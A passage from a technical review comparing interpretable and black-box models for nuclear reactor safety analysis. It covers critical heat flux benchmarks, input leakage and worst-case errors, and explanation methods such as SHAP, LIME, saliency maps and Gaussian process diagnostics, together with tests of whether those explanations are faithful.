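The network's 1.5 percent is itself suspiciously good, since Furlong and colleagues' networks had an average error of 8.8 percent on the same tube database. The choice of inputs probably explains the difference. In an evenly heated tube, the heat entering the water equals the energy the water gains, so the heat flux is

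$$q = \frac{G D\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}})}{4L},$$

where $G$ is the mass flow per unit area, $D$ the diameter, $L$ the heated length, and $h$ the water's energy content per kilogram at the outlet and inlet. Panczyk and colleagues gave their models $G$, $D$, $L$, the pressure, the inlet temperature and the steam content at the outlet. The last three determine both values of $h$. A model can therefore recover the measured heat flux from an energy balance without learning anything about when boiling fails. In a reactor calculation, a model that had learned only this balance would return the heat flux the rod is already giving off, and the safety ratio would always be 1.

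This is leakage through the inputs, and splitting the data differently would not remove it. The comparison still shows that the network reproduced the relationship more precisely than the formula did, but it is poor evidence of how well either would predict a boiling crisis. Another of the eight data sets may have leakage from the way it was split. Panczyk and colleagues used a small reactor's symmetry to turn 751 simulations into 3,004 cases. If they split the data after this step, about 97 percent of the test cases had at least one mirrored version in the training set. This would help a model only if it learned the symmetry, so the effect may be small.

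The formulas are hard to read. The one for critical heat flux adds a tangent, a hyperbolic tangent and an arcsine, raises the sum to the fifth power, and adds a fourth power of several logarithms and other functions. Panczyk and colleagues concede that it is harder to understand than W-3, a traditional Westinghouse formula for the same quantity. They had set the program to favour accuracy over simplicity. The formula for the enthalpy-rise factor is so long that it has to be split into seven auxiliary expressions to fit on the page.

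A reviewer can find faults in a model by reading its formula, even when the formula is ugly. The one for critical heat flux includes the inverse hyperbolic tangent of $1.956P - 0.9857$, where $P$ is the pressure, scaled to run from 0 to 1 over the data. This term becomes infinite at $P = 1.015$, where its argument reaches 1, so the predicted critical heat flux grows without limit just above the highest pressure in the data, which makes no physical sense. The formula for fuel temperature has an $R^2$ of 0.996, but it contains a step. Its prediction jumps by about a third of its range when the fuel's heat output passes a point a little over halfway along its own range. A reviewer can find both faults with pencil and paper, whereas finding them in an ordinary network would require trying inputs in the right places.

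### Forty-eight models against a lookup table

The largest comparison of models for critical heat flux is a benchmark run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules. Participants trained models on the public tube database, and the organisers compared these models with the 2006 lookup table. The table gives a critical heat flux for each combination of pressure, flow and steam content in a tube 8 millimetres wide, with correction factors for other shapes. It contains little physical theory, but a reviewer can compare any entry with its neighbours.

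*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) presented preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. About two thirds were neural networks, and most of the rest were built from decision trees. Nearly all used either inlet or outlet conditions as inputs, but not both, so they could not calculate critical heat flux directly from the energy balance.

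On the public database, the best models had errors three to five times lower than the table's. Their advantage was smaller on 560 measurements from four other data sets, which the organisers had kept back. The best models' errors were two to three times lower than the table's where these measurements fell within the range of the public data, and up to two times lower for tubes wider than any in the public data. For critical heat flux, black boxes are therefore substantially more accurate than the established method, even on measurements from sources not used to train them.

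Larger models were generally more accurate within the range of the data, unlike at Salem. The public database is large and critical heat flux depends closely on the inputs, so a large model has more detail to learn. Most of the models had more parameters than there were measurements, but the organisers saw no obvious sign of overfitting.

The organisers also checked physical trends by varying one input in equal steps, holding the others fixed, and plotting the predictions. With ten such series, an engineer could see whether each model's curve was smooth and bent the right way. The predictions mostly agreed on the effects of flow and steam content where measurements existed. They agreed less on the effect of tube diameter, and some were oddly constant. Where there were no measurements, the curves spread widely, even inside the overall range of the data. A ranking by average error would miss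 this disagreement, because error can't be calculated without measurements.

The benchmark compares black-box models with a table from 2006, so it doesn't isolate how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability. A team that put the same effort into a modern interpretable model might close some of the gap. The benchmark also provides little evidence about how Gaussian processes compare in general. Imperial College London submitted the only one, a "deep" version that stacks several in layers.

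### Additive models against neural networks

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on generalised additive models, an interpretable class of models. It reviews 143 papers that tested both these models and neural networks on the same real data. The papers covered 430 data sets, including 141 from engineering, mathematics and computer science.

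The original researchers declared the neural network better on 27 percent of the data sets and the additive model better on 19 percent. On most of the others they gave no clear verdict. Doohan and colleagues therefore analysed the reported errors themselves, using the logarithm of the ratio

$$\log\frac{\text{error of additive model}}{\text{error of network}},$$

which is positive when the network wins. The ratios scattered around zero, with no consistent winner. On one measure of classification accuracy, additive models did better on small data sets in papers from before 2017, and networks had a slight lead on large ones in the early years. Both differences had faded in recent papers.

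This does not show that the two are equally accurate. For an engineering paper from 2011 with a small data set and a small network, the estimated log ratio is 0.11 with a standard error of 0.28, so the additive model's typical error could plausibly be from a third lower than the network's to nearly twice as high. The networks were also tiny by current standards. Where papers reported the size, the median was 21 parameters, and most networks had a single hidden layer.

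About three quarters of the variation in error ratios that the analysis could not explain was between papers, and the rest was between data sets within a paper. Teams may have worked on different kinds of problem, or they may have tuned one method more carefully than the other. Few papers gave enough detail to tell which.

A small structural example shows how much the analyst's choices can matter. The deflection of a beam fixed at one end is proportional to $P L^3$, where $P$ is the load at the free end and $L$ the length. With loads of 1 and 2 and lengths of 1 and 2, in convenient units, the best additive model gives:

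| Load | Length | True deflection | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 9.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 14.25 |

The additive model predicts a negative deflection for the stiffest case and too small a deflection for the most dangerous one, because a sum of separate curves cannot represent a product. A neural network or a Gaussian process could learn the product from enough simulated beams, and would look far more accurate. But this gap is due to the choice of variables. If the analyst takes logarithms first, the relationship becomes $\log P + 3 \log L$, which an additive model fits exactly. Black boxes can benefit from such preparation too. In the critical heat flux benchmark, a team from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology trained its neural network on logarithms of physically meaningful ratios, and the organisers reported that logarithms improved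 performance.

### What an average error hides

Most of these comparisons rank models by average error, but a regulator is more concerned with the worst errors. Suppose model A overpredicts critical heat flux by 5 percent in every case. Model B overpredicts it by 2 percent in 99 cases out of 100 and by 60 percent in the other. B has the lower average error, at about 2.6 percent, but its 60 percent error is the one that could hide a loss of cooling.

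Squaring the errors before averaging gives large ones more weight. The root-mean-square error is 5 percent for A and 6.3 percent for B, which reverses the ranking. The same reversal occurred in Panczyk and colleagues' results for the radial power factor, where the network had a slightly lower average error than the formula but a much worse $R^2$ because it made a few large errors.

Even a strict statistical limit can miss such cases. B's error stays within 2 percent 95 percent of the time. The larger errors would be tolerable if they were scattered at random, but they may all occur at low flow and high pressure, where the data are thin. B would then make the 60 percent error every time an accident took the reactor into that region. Reviewers can check for this by calculating errors separately for each region of the data, though the rarest conditions often have too few measurements for a reliable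 figure.

Imbalanced data has a similar effect in fault detection. If one reading in a thousand comes from a failing component, a model that never raises an alarm is right 99.9 percent of the time. Walker and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting recall.

Furlong (2025) found that the learned models reduced a reactor program's tendency to overpredict critical heat flux, which is more dangerous than underpredicting it.

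### Where the gap is small and where it is large

The accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models tends to be small when the data are noisy or scarce, the inputs already have a clear meaning, and their effects roughly add up. Pump records with balanced classes and many of the measurement tables in Doohan and colleagues' review fit this description. A developer who proposes a black box for such a task should be able to show what it gains over a small decision tree or an additive model.

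The accuracy advantage of black-box models tends to be large when data are plentiful and precise and the inputs interact strongly. Critical heat flux is the best-documented example. Peak power in a reactor core may be another, since the formula's error there was about three times the network's. Surrogate models often meet these conditions, because engineers can run a noise-free simulation as many times as computing time allows. However, the fuel-temperature data also came from a calculation, and the formula was more accurate than the network on them.

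Benchmarks can only cover conditions that someone has measured. Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* that most recent work on learned models of critical heat flux uses tubes. The first phase of the Nuclear Energy Agency's benchmark used only evenly heated tubes, whereas a reactor's fuel produces more heat at some heights than at others. For the second phase, Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025) have gathered measurements from unevenly heated tubes in *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power*, and the organisers plan to add rod bundles later. Until those results are available, the black boxes' lead of two to three times applies only to tubes, which are simpler than the reactor fuel a regulator has to license.

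## How neural network and Gaussian process predictions are explained

A developer who chooses a black box for its accuracy can still send the reviewer an explanation of how the model behaves. Most explanation methods run the trained model many times on altered inputs and summarise how the output changes. Some explain a single prediction and others the whole model. Depending on the method, the reviewer may receive a bar chart, a curve, a heat map or a list of measurements.

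### Shapley values

Palar and colleagues recommend feature attribution for diagnosing engineering models. Its best-known form is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction.

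Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B. With neither input known, the best guess at the output is its average, 10. Knowing only A changes the guess to 14, knowing only B changes it to 12, and knowing both gives the actual prediction, 20. The credit due to each input depends on which one becomes known first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
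| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

A contributes 6 and B contributes 4, which together account for the increase from 10 to 20. Alone, A adds 4 and B adds 2. The remaining 4 appears only when both are known, and the rule splits it equally between them. A reviewer who sees only the 6 and the 4 can't tell that the inputs interact, because a model that added 6 for A and 4 for B would produce the same chart. Palar and colleagues describe an extension that reports the interaction separately.

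With $M$ inputs, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a set that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

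Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula has three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the input matters more. These properties determine the contributions once the values $v(S)$ are fixed. The analyst still has to decide how to calculate $v(S)$, since most models can't run with an input missing. The usual method replaces the missing inputs with values from background data and averages the resulting predictions, which is simplest if the inputs are assumed to vary independently.

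The choice of background data also affects the answer. For a linear model under that assumption, an input's contribution is its coefficient times its difference from the background average. If the coefficient is 0.3 and the input is 16, the contribution is 0.6 against an average of 14 but 1.2 against an average of 12. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the chart compares an accident with normal operation or with all the simulated accidents.

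An exact calculation needs a value for every combination of inputs, and the number of combinations grows from 32 for five inputs to more than a billion for 30. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP tests only a sample of the combinations and finds the contributions by weighted linear regression. In the example with A and B, where the separate effects are 4 and 2, the regression finds the contributions $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ that minimise $(4-\phi_A)^2 + (2-\phi_B)^2$ subject to $\phi_A+\phi_B=10$. The solution is again 6 and 4.

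A bar chart shows how one prediction is built up, starting at the average and adding each contribution in turn. To describe the whole model, analysts repeat the calculation for many predictions and average the absolute values of the contributions.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one input. The program generates altered copies of that input, runs the black box on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then chooses the simple model $g$, usually linear, that minimises

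$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $D$ is the distance from the original input $x$ to the copy $z$, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, for example by counting the inputs that $g$ uses. The reviewer receives the coefficients of $g$ as a bar chart showing which inputs raise the output and which lower it.

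The small network introduced earlier, $y = \max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-1)$, rises until $x=1$ and then falls. A line fitted to points spread evenly within 0.1 of $x=0.8$ has a slope of 1. If the points extend 0.8 on either side, the slope is 0.37, because the neighbourhood now includes part of the falling section. Each line is the best fit to its points, so a LIME chart means little unless the analyst reports the size of the neighbourhood.

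LIME's slopes estimate how much a prediction would change if an input changed slightly, while SHAP's contributions measure how far each input moved the prediction from the average. For the model $y=3x$ at a point where $x$ equals its average, LIME gives a slope of 3 and SHAP gives a contribution of zero. A reviewer needs the slope to judge how sensitive a prediction is to measurement error, and the contribution to understand why a prediction is unusual.

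### A fouled cooling-water intake at Salem

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory applied both methods to the blocked pumps at the Salem nuclear plant in *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022). Plant engineers already knew that when debris reduces the flow, the water leaves the condenser warmer because there is less of it to carry away the heat. They also knew that the pump's motor usually draws more current.

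In July 2018, for example, the temperature rise of the water at one intake went from 14 to 16 degrees Fahrenheit, and the motor current went from 231 to 245 amps. If the heat load was unchanged, the larger temperature rise means that water flow fell by about an eighth. After workers cleaned the intake in August, the temperature rise returned to 14 degrees and the plant's output increased by 30 to 40 megawatts.

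Agarwal and colleagues trained XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees, on 13,768 readings from all but one of the pumps. The model was right on 89.3 percent of the 1,566 readings from the remaining pump. Its inputs were the water's temperature rise, the motor current, and the temperatures of the motor's inboard bearing, outboard bearing and stator winding.

One test reading was taken at 8 p.m. on 2 February 2018, when the intake was fouled. In the SHAP chart for this reading, the score rises from the model's average of 0.504 to 1.80, and a higher score means fouling is more likely. The five contributions add up to about 1.30, and the largest comes from the temperature rise. Agarwal and colleagues give the probability of fouling as 94 percent.

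They then deleted single inputs from this reading to imitate a failed sensor. Without the temperature rise, the score fell to 0.57 and the probability to 68 percent. Without the motor current, the figures were 1.22 and 82 percent. The two drops in the score, 1.23 and 0.58, add up to 1.81, which is more than the 1.30 there was to explain. The same thing happens in the example with A and B, where removing A loses 8 and removing B loses 6 although only 10 separates the prediction from the average. SHAP's averaging avoids this double counting. (The comparison is rough, because XGBoost deals with a missing reading by a built-in rule and does not average over possible values.)

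In the LIME example, a random forest classified a reading as fouled with 82 percent confidence, mainly because of an exceptionally high temperature rise. Both bearing temperatures also counted towards fouling. The winding temperature and the motor current, which was within normal limits, counted against it.

An engineer could confirm the main reason without trusting the model, because a blockage should cause a high temperature rise and the plant's instruments show that rise directly. The normal motor current is weak evidence against a blockage, because fouling occasionally lowers the current instead of raising it.

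The outboard-bearing temperature is harder to accept as a reason because it varies with the weather. In the LIME chart, a low value counted towards fouling, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this may be because more blockages happen in winter. If so, the model is partly using the bearing temperature to infer the season. That may improve its accuracy at Salem, but the season doesn't indicate the state of the pump, and relying on it could cause errors at a plant where debris peaks in summer. Adding air temperature as an input would help separate the effect of the season from the condition of the motor.

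Agarwal and colleagues also averaged the explanations over many readings to rank the inputs for the forest and for a neural network:

| Input | SHAP, network | SHAP, forest | LIME, network | LIME, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature rise | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.291 | 0.276 |
| Motor current | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.122 |
| Outboard-bearing temperature | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Inboard-bearing temperature | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.089 | 0.031 |
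| Winding temperature | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

SHAP and LIME both rank the temperature rise first, but SHAP ranks the outboard bearing second, while LIME ranks the motor current second. A model may still perform about as well without a highly ranked input. The forest was right 83.8 percent of the time with all five inputs and 83.4 percent of the time when the team retrained it without the temperature rise, a difference well within the variation between runs. The other inputs evidently carry much of the same information.

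An engineer cannot confirm from any of these charts that the intake was blocked at the time, and needs the cleaning records or an inspection to do so. The team took its own labels from the plant's work orders and logs.

### Heat maps for images and signals

A model that detects cracks in weld images takes thousands of pixels as inputs, too many for a bar chart. Analysts instead colour each pixel by its effect on the model's score for "crack". The simplest version uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. The reviewer sees this map laid over the original image and can check whether the model responds to the weld or to something irrelevant, such as a label at the edge of the film. The map does not show what the model detected, so a bright patch over a scratch looks the same whether the model classified the scratch correctly or as a crack.

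A gradient can also be zero for a pixel that mattered a great deal. Suppose the score rises in step with a pixel's brightness until both reach 1 and then stays level. At a brightness of 3 the gradient is zero, even though the pixel raised the score from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Palar and colleagues survey, avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image $x$:

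$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the pixel gets $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, the full amount. The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the scores of the two images. Another popular method, Grad-CAM, takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, where each value still corresponds to an area of the picture, so its maps mark areas rather than single pixels.

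Engineers also train networks on three-dimensional simulations with very many mesh points. Son, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI*, argue that standard heat maps do not always relate to the terms engineers use. To recognise how a car body vibrates, the Siemens team represents it as a network of structural regions that engineers already discuss in design reviews, so an explanation can name a region instead of colouring thousands of points.

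Signals such as spectra need different treatment because neighbouring values rise and fall together. Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026), in *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, studied programs that infer the gases in a distant planet's atmosphere from its spectrum. Changing one wavelength at a time produces spectra that no real atmosphere could have, so they shifted groups of neighbouring wavelengths together. They first tried this on an established physics-based program, for which they could work out independently which wavelengths should matter. They applied the method to a neural network only after the results agreed for the gases that the program could measure. Developers of models for vibration or pressure signals could likewise test an explanation method first where the right answer is known.

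### Partial dependence curves

Partial dependence curves show how a model responds to one input over its whole range. The program sets that input to a chosen value in every row of the data, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for a series of values gives the curve

$$\bar f_1(x_1) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_1, x_2^{(i)}, \dots, x_m^{(i)}\bigr).$$

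An engineer can check whether the curve rises where physics says it should and whether it has sudden jumps.

The average in a partial dependence curve can hide opposite trends. Take the model $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$, where each input is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Raising $x_2$ from −1 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 2 when $x_1=1$, but lowers it from 0 to −2 when $x_1=-1$. The partial dependence curve for $x_2$ is therefore flat at zero, as if $x_2$ had no effect. Individual conditional expectation plots show both trends by drawing a separate line for each row of data. The critical heat flux benchmark's organisers used such lines to check physical trends.

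Both kinds of plot can include combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a low pressure with a flow that engineers have measured only at high pressure. Accumulated local effects reduce this problem. This method divides an input's range into short intervals, calculates the average change in the prediction across each interval using only the data points in that interval, and adds up the averages.

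### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example shows the smallest change to the inputs that would give a different output. Suppose, as an invented case, that a model calls an intake fouled when

$$0.5\,(\Delta T - 14) + 0.05\,(I - 231) > 1,$$

where $\Delta T$ is the temperature rise in degrees and $I$ the motor current in amps. A reading of 16 degrees and 245 amps scores 1.7. The model would call the intake healthy if the temperature rise were 1.4 degrees lower, or if the current were 14 amps lower. Which change counts as smaller depends on how the analyst weighs degrees against amps. In a real pump the two tend to change together, so the search should consider only combinations that could physically occur.

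Counterfactuals suit yes-or-no outputs best, but analysts can also use them for a continuous quantity by setting a target value. For a model of critical heat flux, a reviewer might ask for the smallest drop in flow that would bring the predicted safety ratio down to its limit. The answer is the model's estimate of how far the operating point is from the limit, which may differ from the real distance.

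A related method lists the inputs that are sufficient for a prediction. An Anchor explanation is a rule such as "if the temperature rise is above 16 degrees, the model predicts fouling", together with the share of tested variations for which the rule held. Palar and colleagues also describe a strict form, the abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the same output whatever the other inputs are. A program proves this by logic instead of sampling. Such proofs are quick for a single decision tree but can take impractically long for large collections of trees.

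### Simple models that imitate complex ones

Analysts can also run the black box on many inputs and fit an interpretable model, such as a small decision tree or a short formula, to its outputs. The reviewer receives the complete fitted model and a figure for how closely it matches the black box. That figure does not measure accuracy, because the fitted model can match the black box almost perfectly and repeat all its errors.

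The machine-learning literature often calls these imitations "surrogate models". In engineering, the same term means a fast replacement for a simulation, and such a surrogate is often the black box that needs explaining. If a tree imitates a neural network that replaces an airflow simulation, the tree is three steps away from the real airflow, and each step can introduce errors. Palar and colleagues point out that an explanation of a surrogate describes the surrogate, and applies to the simulation only where the two agree closely.

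A decision tree can match any classifier's decisions exactly, but the tree may be far too large to read. A tree limited to, say, ten questions has to leave out some of the behaviour of a strongly nonlinear model. This is why Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations.

### Explanations specific to Gaussian processes

Analysts can use any of the methods above on a Gaussian process, and its structure allows others. Vadrevu (2026), in *SHARC*, states the auditor's complaint that a Gaussian process is a black box, however well it predicts, because one cannot derive what each input contributes to the result, as one can with a traditional bank-risk formula.

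The easiest explanation to obtain is the list of length-scales. A common kernel gives each input its own length-scale $\ell_j$:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} \frac{(x_j - x_j')^2}{\ell_j^2}\right).$$

If the length-scale $\ell_j$ is very large, differences in input $j$ hardly affect the similarity of two points, so the prediction hardly changes with that input. Fitting the model sets the length-scales automatically. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, generated 120 data points from a function of one input and added a second input with no effect. The fitted length-scales were about 1.7 for the first input and 140 for the second. A reviewer can compare length-scales in seconds if the developer put all the inputs on a common scale before fitting.

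The list is less reliable for comparing inputs that all have some effect. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, tested eight inputs that contributed equally to the variation in the output, some with a nearly linear effect and others with a strongly curved one. They fitted a Gaussian process to 300 points and repeated this 200 times with new data. The length-scales made the nearly linear inputs appear far less important than the curved ones, because a length-scale measures how quickly the function bends along an input, not how much the output changes in total. An engineer who dropped inputs with long length-scales could therefore discard one with a large, steady effect.

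The data may also fail to determine the length-scales precisely. *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017) explains that the data determine the ratio of length-scale to overall variability better than either number separately. Cai notes that two fits with nearly identical predictions can therefore have visibly different length-scales, though the ranking of the inputs is usually more stable. The ranking also becomes less reliable with more inputs. When Cai added irrelevant inputs until there were 40, the two strongest real inputs still stood out, but the weakest was hard to tell from the irrelevant ones.

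An additive kernel produces a model that the reviewer can plot piece by piece. If the kernel is a sum, $k = k_1(x_1,x_1') + k_2(x_2,x_2')$, the predicted mean is a sum as well:

$$m(x_*) = \underbrace{k_{1*}^{\top} K^{-1} y}_{\text{depends only on } x_1} + \underbrace{k_{2*}^{\top} K^{-1} y}_{\text{depends only on } x_2}.$$

An additive Gaussian process predicts with a sum of parts. A part that depends on one input is a curve, and an extra kernel for a pair of inputs adds a surface that shows their interaction. The division into parts is not unique without a further rule, because raising one curve by 5 and lowering another by 5 leaves every prediction unchanged. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) presents a kernel that removes this ambiguity. On a range of data sets, the resulting models predicted as well as the best alternatives, using only parts that each depend on a few inputs.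 The method assumes that the inputs are independent, which is often untrue of plant data.

The same kernel also gives an exact formula for Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each input. The first-order index is the share due to one input alone, and the total index adds all the interactions that involve it:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_i^T = S_i + \text{(all interactions with } x_i).$$

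In the earlier example, $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$, the variance is 2, half from $x_1$ alone and half from the interaction. The first-order indices of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are therefore 0.5 and 0, and their total indices are 1 and 0.5. An engineer who looked only at first-order indices would discard $x_2$, even though it affects the output through the interaction, which the total index includes. Analysts can estimate Sobol indices for any model, including a neural network, by running it many times. The indices depend on the range that the analyst assumes for each input, and they don't show whether an input raises or lowers the output.

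A Gaussian process also lets the reviewer trace a prediction back to measurements. Each measured value has a weight in the predicted mean, given by $w = K^{-1}k_*$, whereas a neural network does not provide a weight for each measurement. A program can print the ten measurements with the largest weights, and the reviewer can then look up which laboratory made them and whether the test rig resembled the reactor.

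The weights can be negative. Suppose there are measurements at $x=0$ and $x=1$, the kernel is $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$, and the model predicts at $x=-1$. The weights are 0.83 and −0.37. The second is negative because a high value at $x=1$ suggests that the quantity is rising, and so that it is lower at $x=-1$. A measurement can therefore strongly influence the prediction by pushing it away from the measured value, so the program should sort the weights by absolute value.

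Shapley values can also reflect the model's uncertainty. A Gaussian process represents a range of functions that fit the data, and each would give somewhat different contributions. *Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) develops a method, GP-SHAP, that reports a distribution for each contribution instead of a single number. A variant also includes the error from estimating Shapley values by sampling. A reviewer might learn that pressure contributed 6 plus or minus 1, or 6 plus or minus 7, rather than just 6. With plus or minus 7, the data don't establish whether pressure raised or lowered the prediction. These ranges are only as reliable as the model's own uncertainty estimates, which someone has to check separately. The algorithms are specific to Gaussian processes, so other models with uncertainty estimates would need their own.

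### Physical constraints and fitted formulas

Developers can also build some readable behaviour into a model from the start. If physics says that a quantity always increases with a certain input, they can design a network that cannot do otherwise. With one layer of units,

$$y = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j x + b_j), \qquad \frac{dy}{dx} = \sum_j v_j w_j\,\sigma'(w_j x + b_j).$$

If training keeps every $v_j$ and $w_j$ at zero or above, and $\sigma$ never decreases, the slope is never negative. The two-unit network from earlier has a weight of −2, which breaks this rule and makes its output fall after $x=1$. Developers can also rule out negative predictions of a quantity by having the network predict its logarithm. For a Gaussian process, Palar and colleagues mention using a physical formula as the mean, so that predictions return to that formula far from the data.

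A constraint guarantees one property for every possible input, so the reviewer doesn't have to plot curves to look for exceptions. It doesn't make the rest of the calculation easier to follow. If the model's output is constrained to rise but the real quantity stops rising at some point, the model will be wrong there. Palar and colleagues advise checking on held-out data that the added knowledge improves the predictions.

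Symbolic regression goes further and looks for an entire formula. In one common version, genetic programming, a program starts with many random formulas and scores each by its error. It then combines parts of the better ones, makes random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Another version starts from a fixed list of possible terms, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $\sin x$, and keeps only the few needed to fit the data. Developers can fit the formula to measurements and use it as the model, or fit it to a neural network's predictions to imitate the network.

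The reviewer receives an equation and can examine its limits, units and behaviour at extreme values. However, genetic programming tends to produce formulas that nobody can follow unless length is penalised, and the long equations from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks have the same problem. Even a short formula can behave in ways that are hard to foresee. Palar and colleagues give the example of the Lorenz equations, which are simple and fully known, but reading them gives little idea of their intricate solutions.

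### Tracing vocabulary to neurons in a language model

A different approach is to examine a network's individual units. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) trained a small language model of about a billion parameters to answer questions about boiling-water reactors. Lee then compared the units in one layer before and after training and picked the six whose activity had changed most. To test whether these units mattered, Lee set their outputs to zero while the model answered questions.

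The score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. Training had raised the average score from 0.027 to 0.150. Silencing all six units lowered it to 0.139, a loss of less than a tenth of that gain. For most of the units, silencing one alone made no significant difference. Some answers lost technical detail. For example, a description of an emergency cooling system no longer included the kind of accident it was for.

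Lee presents the method as a pathway towards assurance for nuclear use, but it falls well short of a licensing argument. The experiment shows that six units have a small effect on wording. Lee did not compare them with six ordinary units, so silencing any six might have caused some of the drop. Lee also acknowledges that the score does not measure whether an answer is factually correct, and a reviewer would need evidence that the answer is correct before considering which units produced it.

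## Whether explanations describe the model truthfully

A reviewer who receives a heat map or a bar chart needs to know whether it describes what the model computes. For a large network, nobody has the true explanation to compare it with. Researchers therefore test explanation methods where they know something about what a faithful explanation must look like. They scramble the model, plant a flaw in it, delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, or use a case with a known answer.

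### Scrambling the network

If a heat map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps at each step. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise, so they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 percent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

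Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map for random weights as for trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes in any image without a trained model. When such a map traces a crack in a weld, an inspector learns only that the image contains an outline.

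Randomising the model's top layers scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients values almost at once, but the bird in the test picture remained visible in the map. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so if the baseline is black, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. With that baseline, the map of a radiograph with a black background can highlight only the bright parts of the image.

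*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) offers an early repair, modifying a method that multiplies gradients by inputs so that the outline largely disappears once the weights are random. But a pass on one network may not carry over to another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), the same method failed on one object detector but passed on others. Passing is also a low bar, because even a map that changed arbitrarily with the weights would pass.

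### Planting a flaw

A stricter test uses a model in which researchers have deliberately planted a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the same tag, pattern or blur to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into that class, and as healthy if it moved fewer than 10 percent.

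The table shows how closely each heat map matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Hands, flawed model | Hands, healthy model | Dogs, flawed model | Dogs, healthy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
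| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

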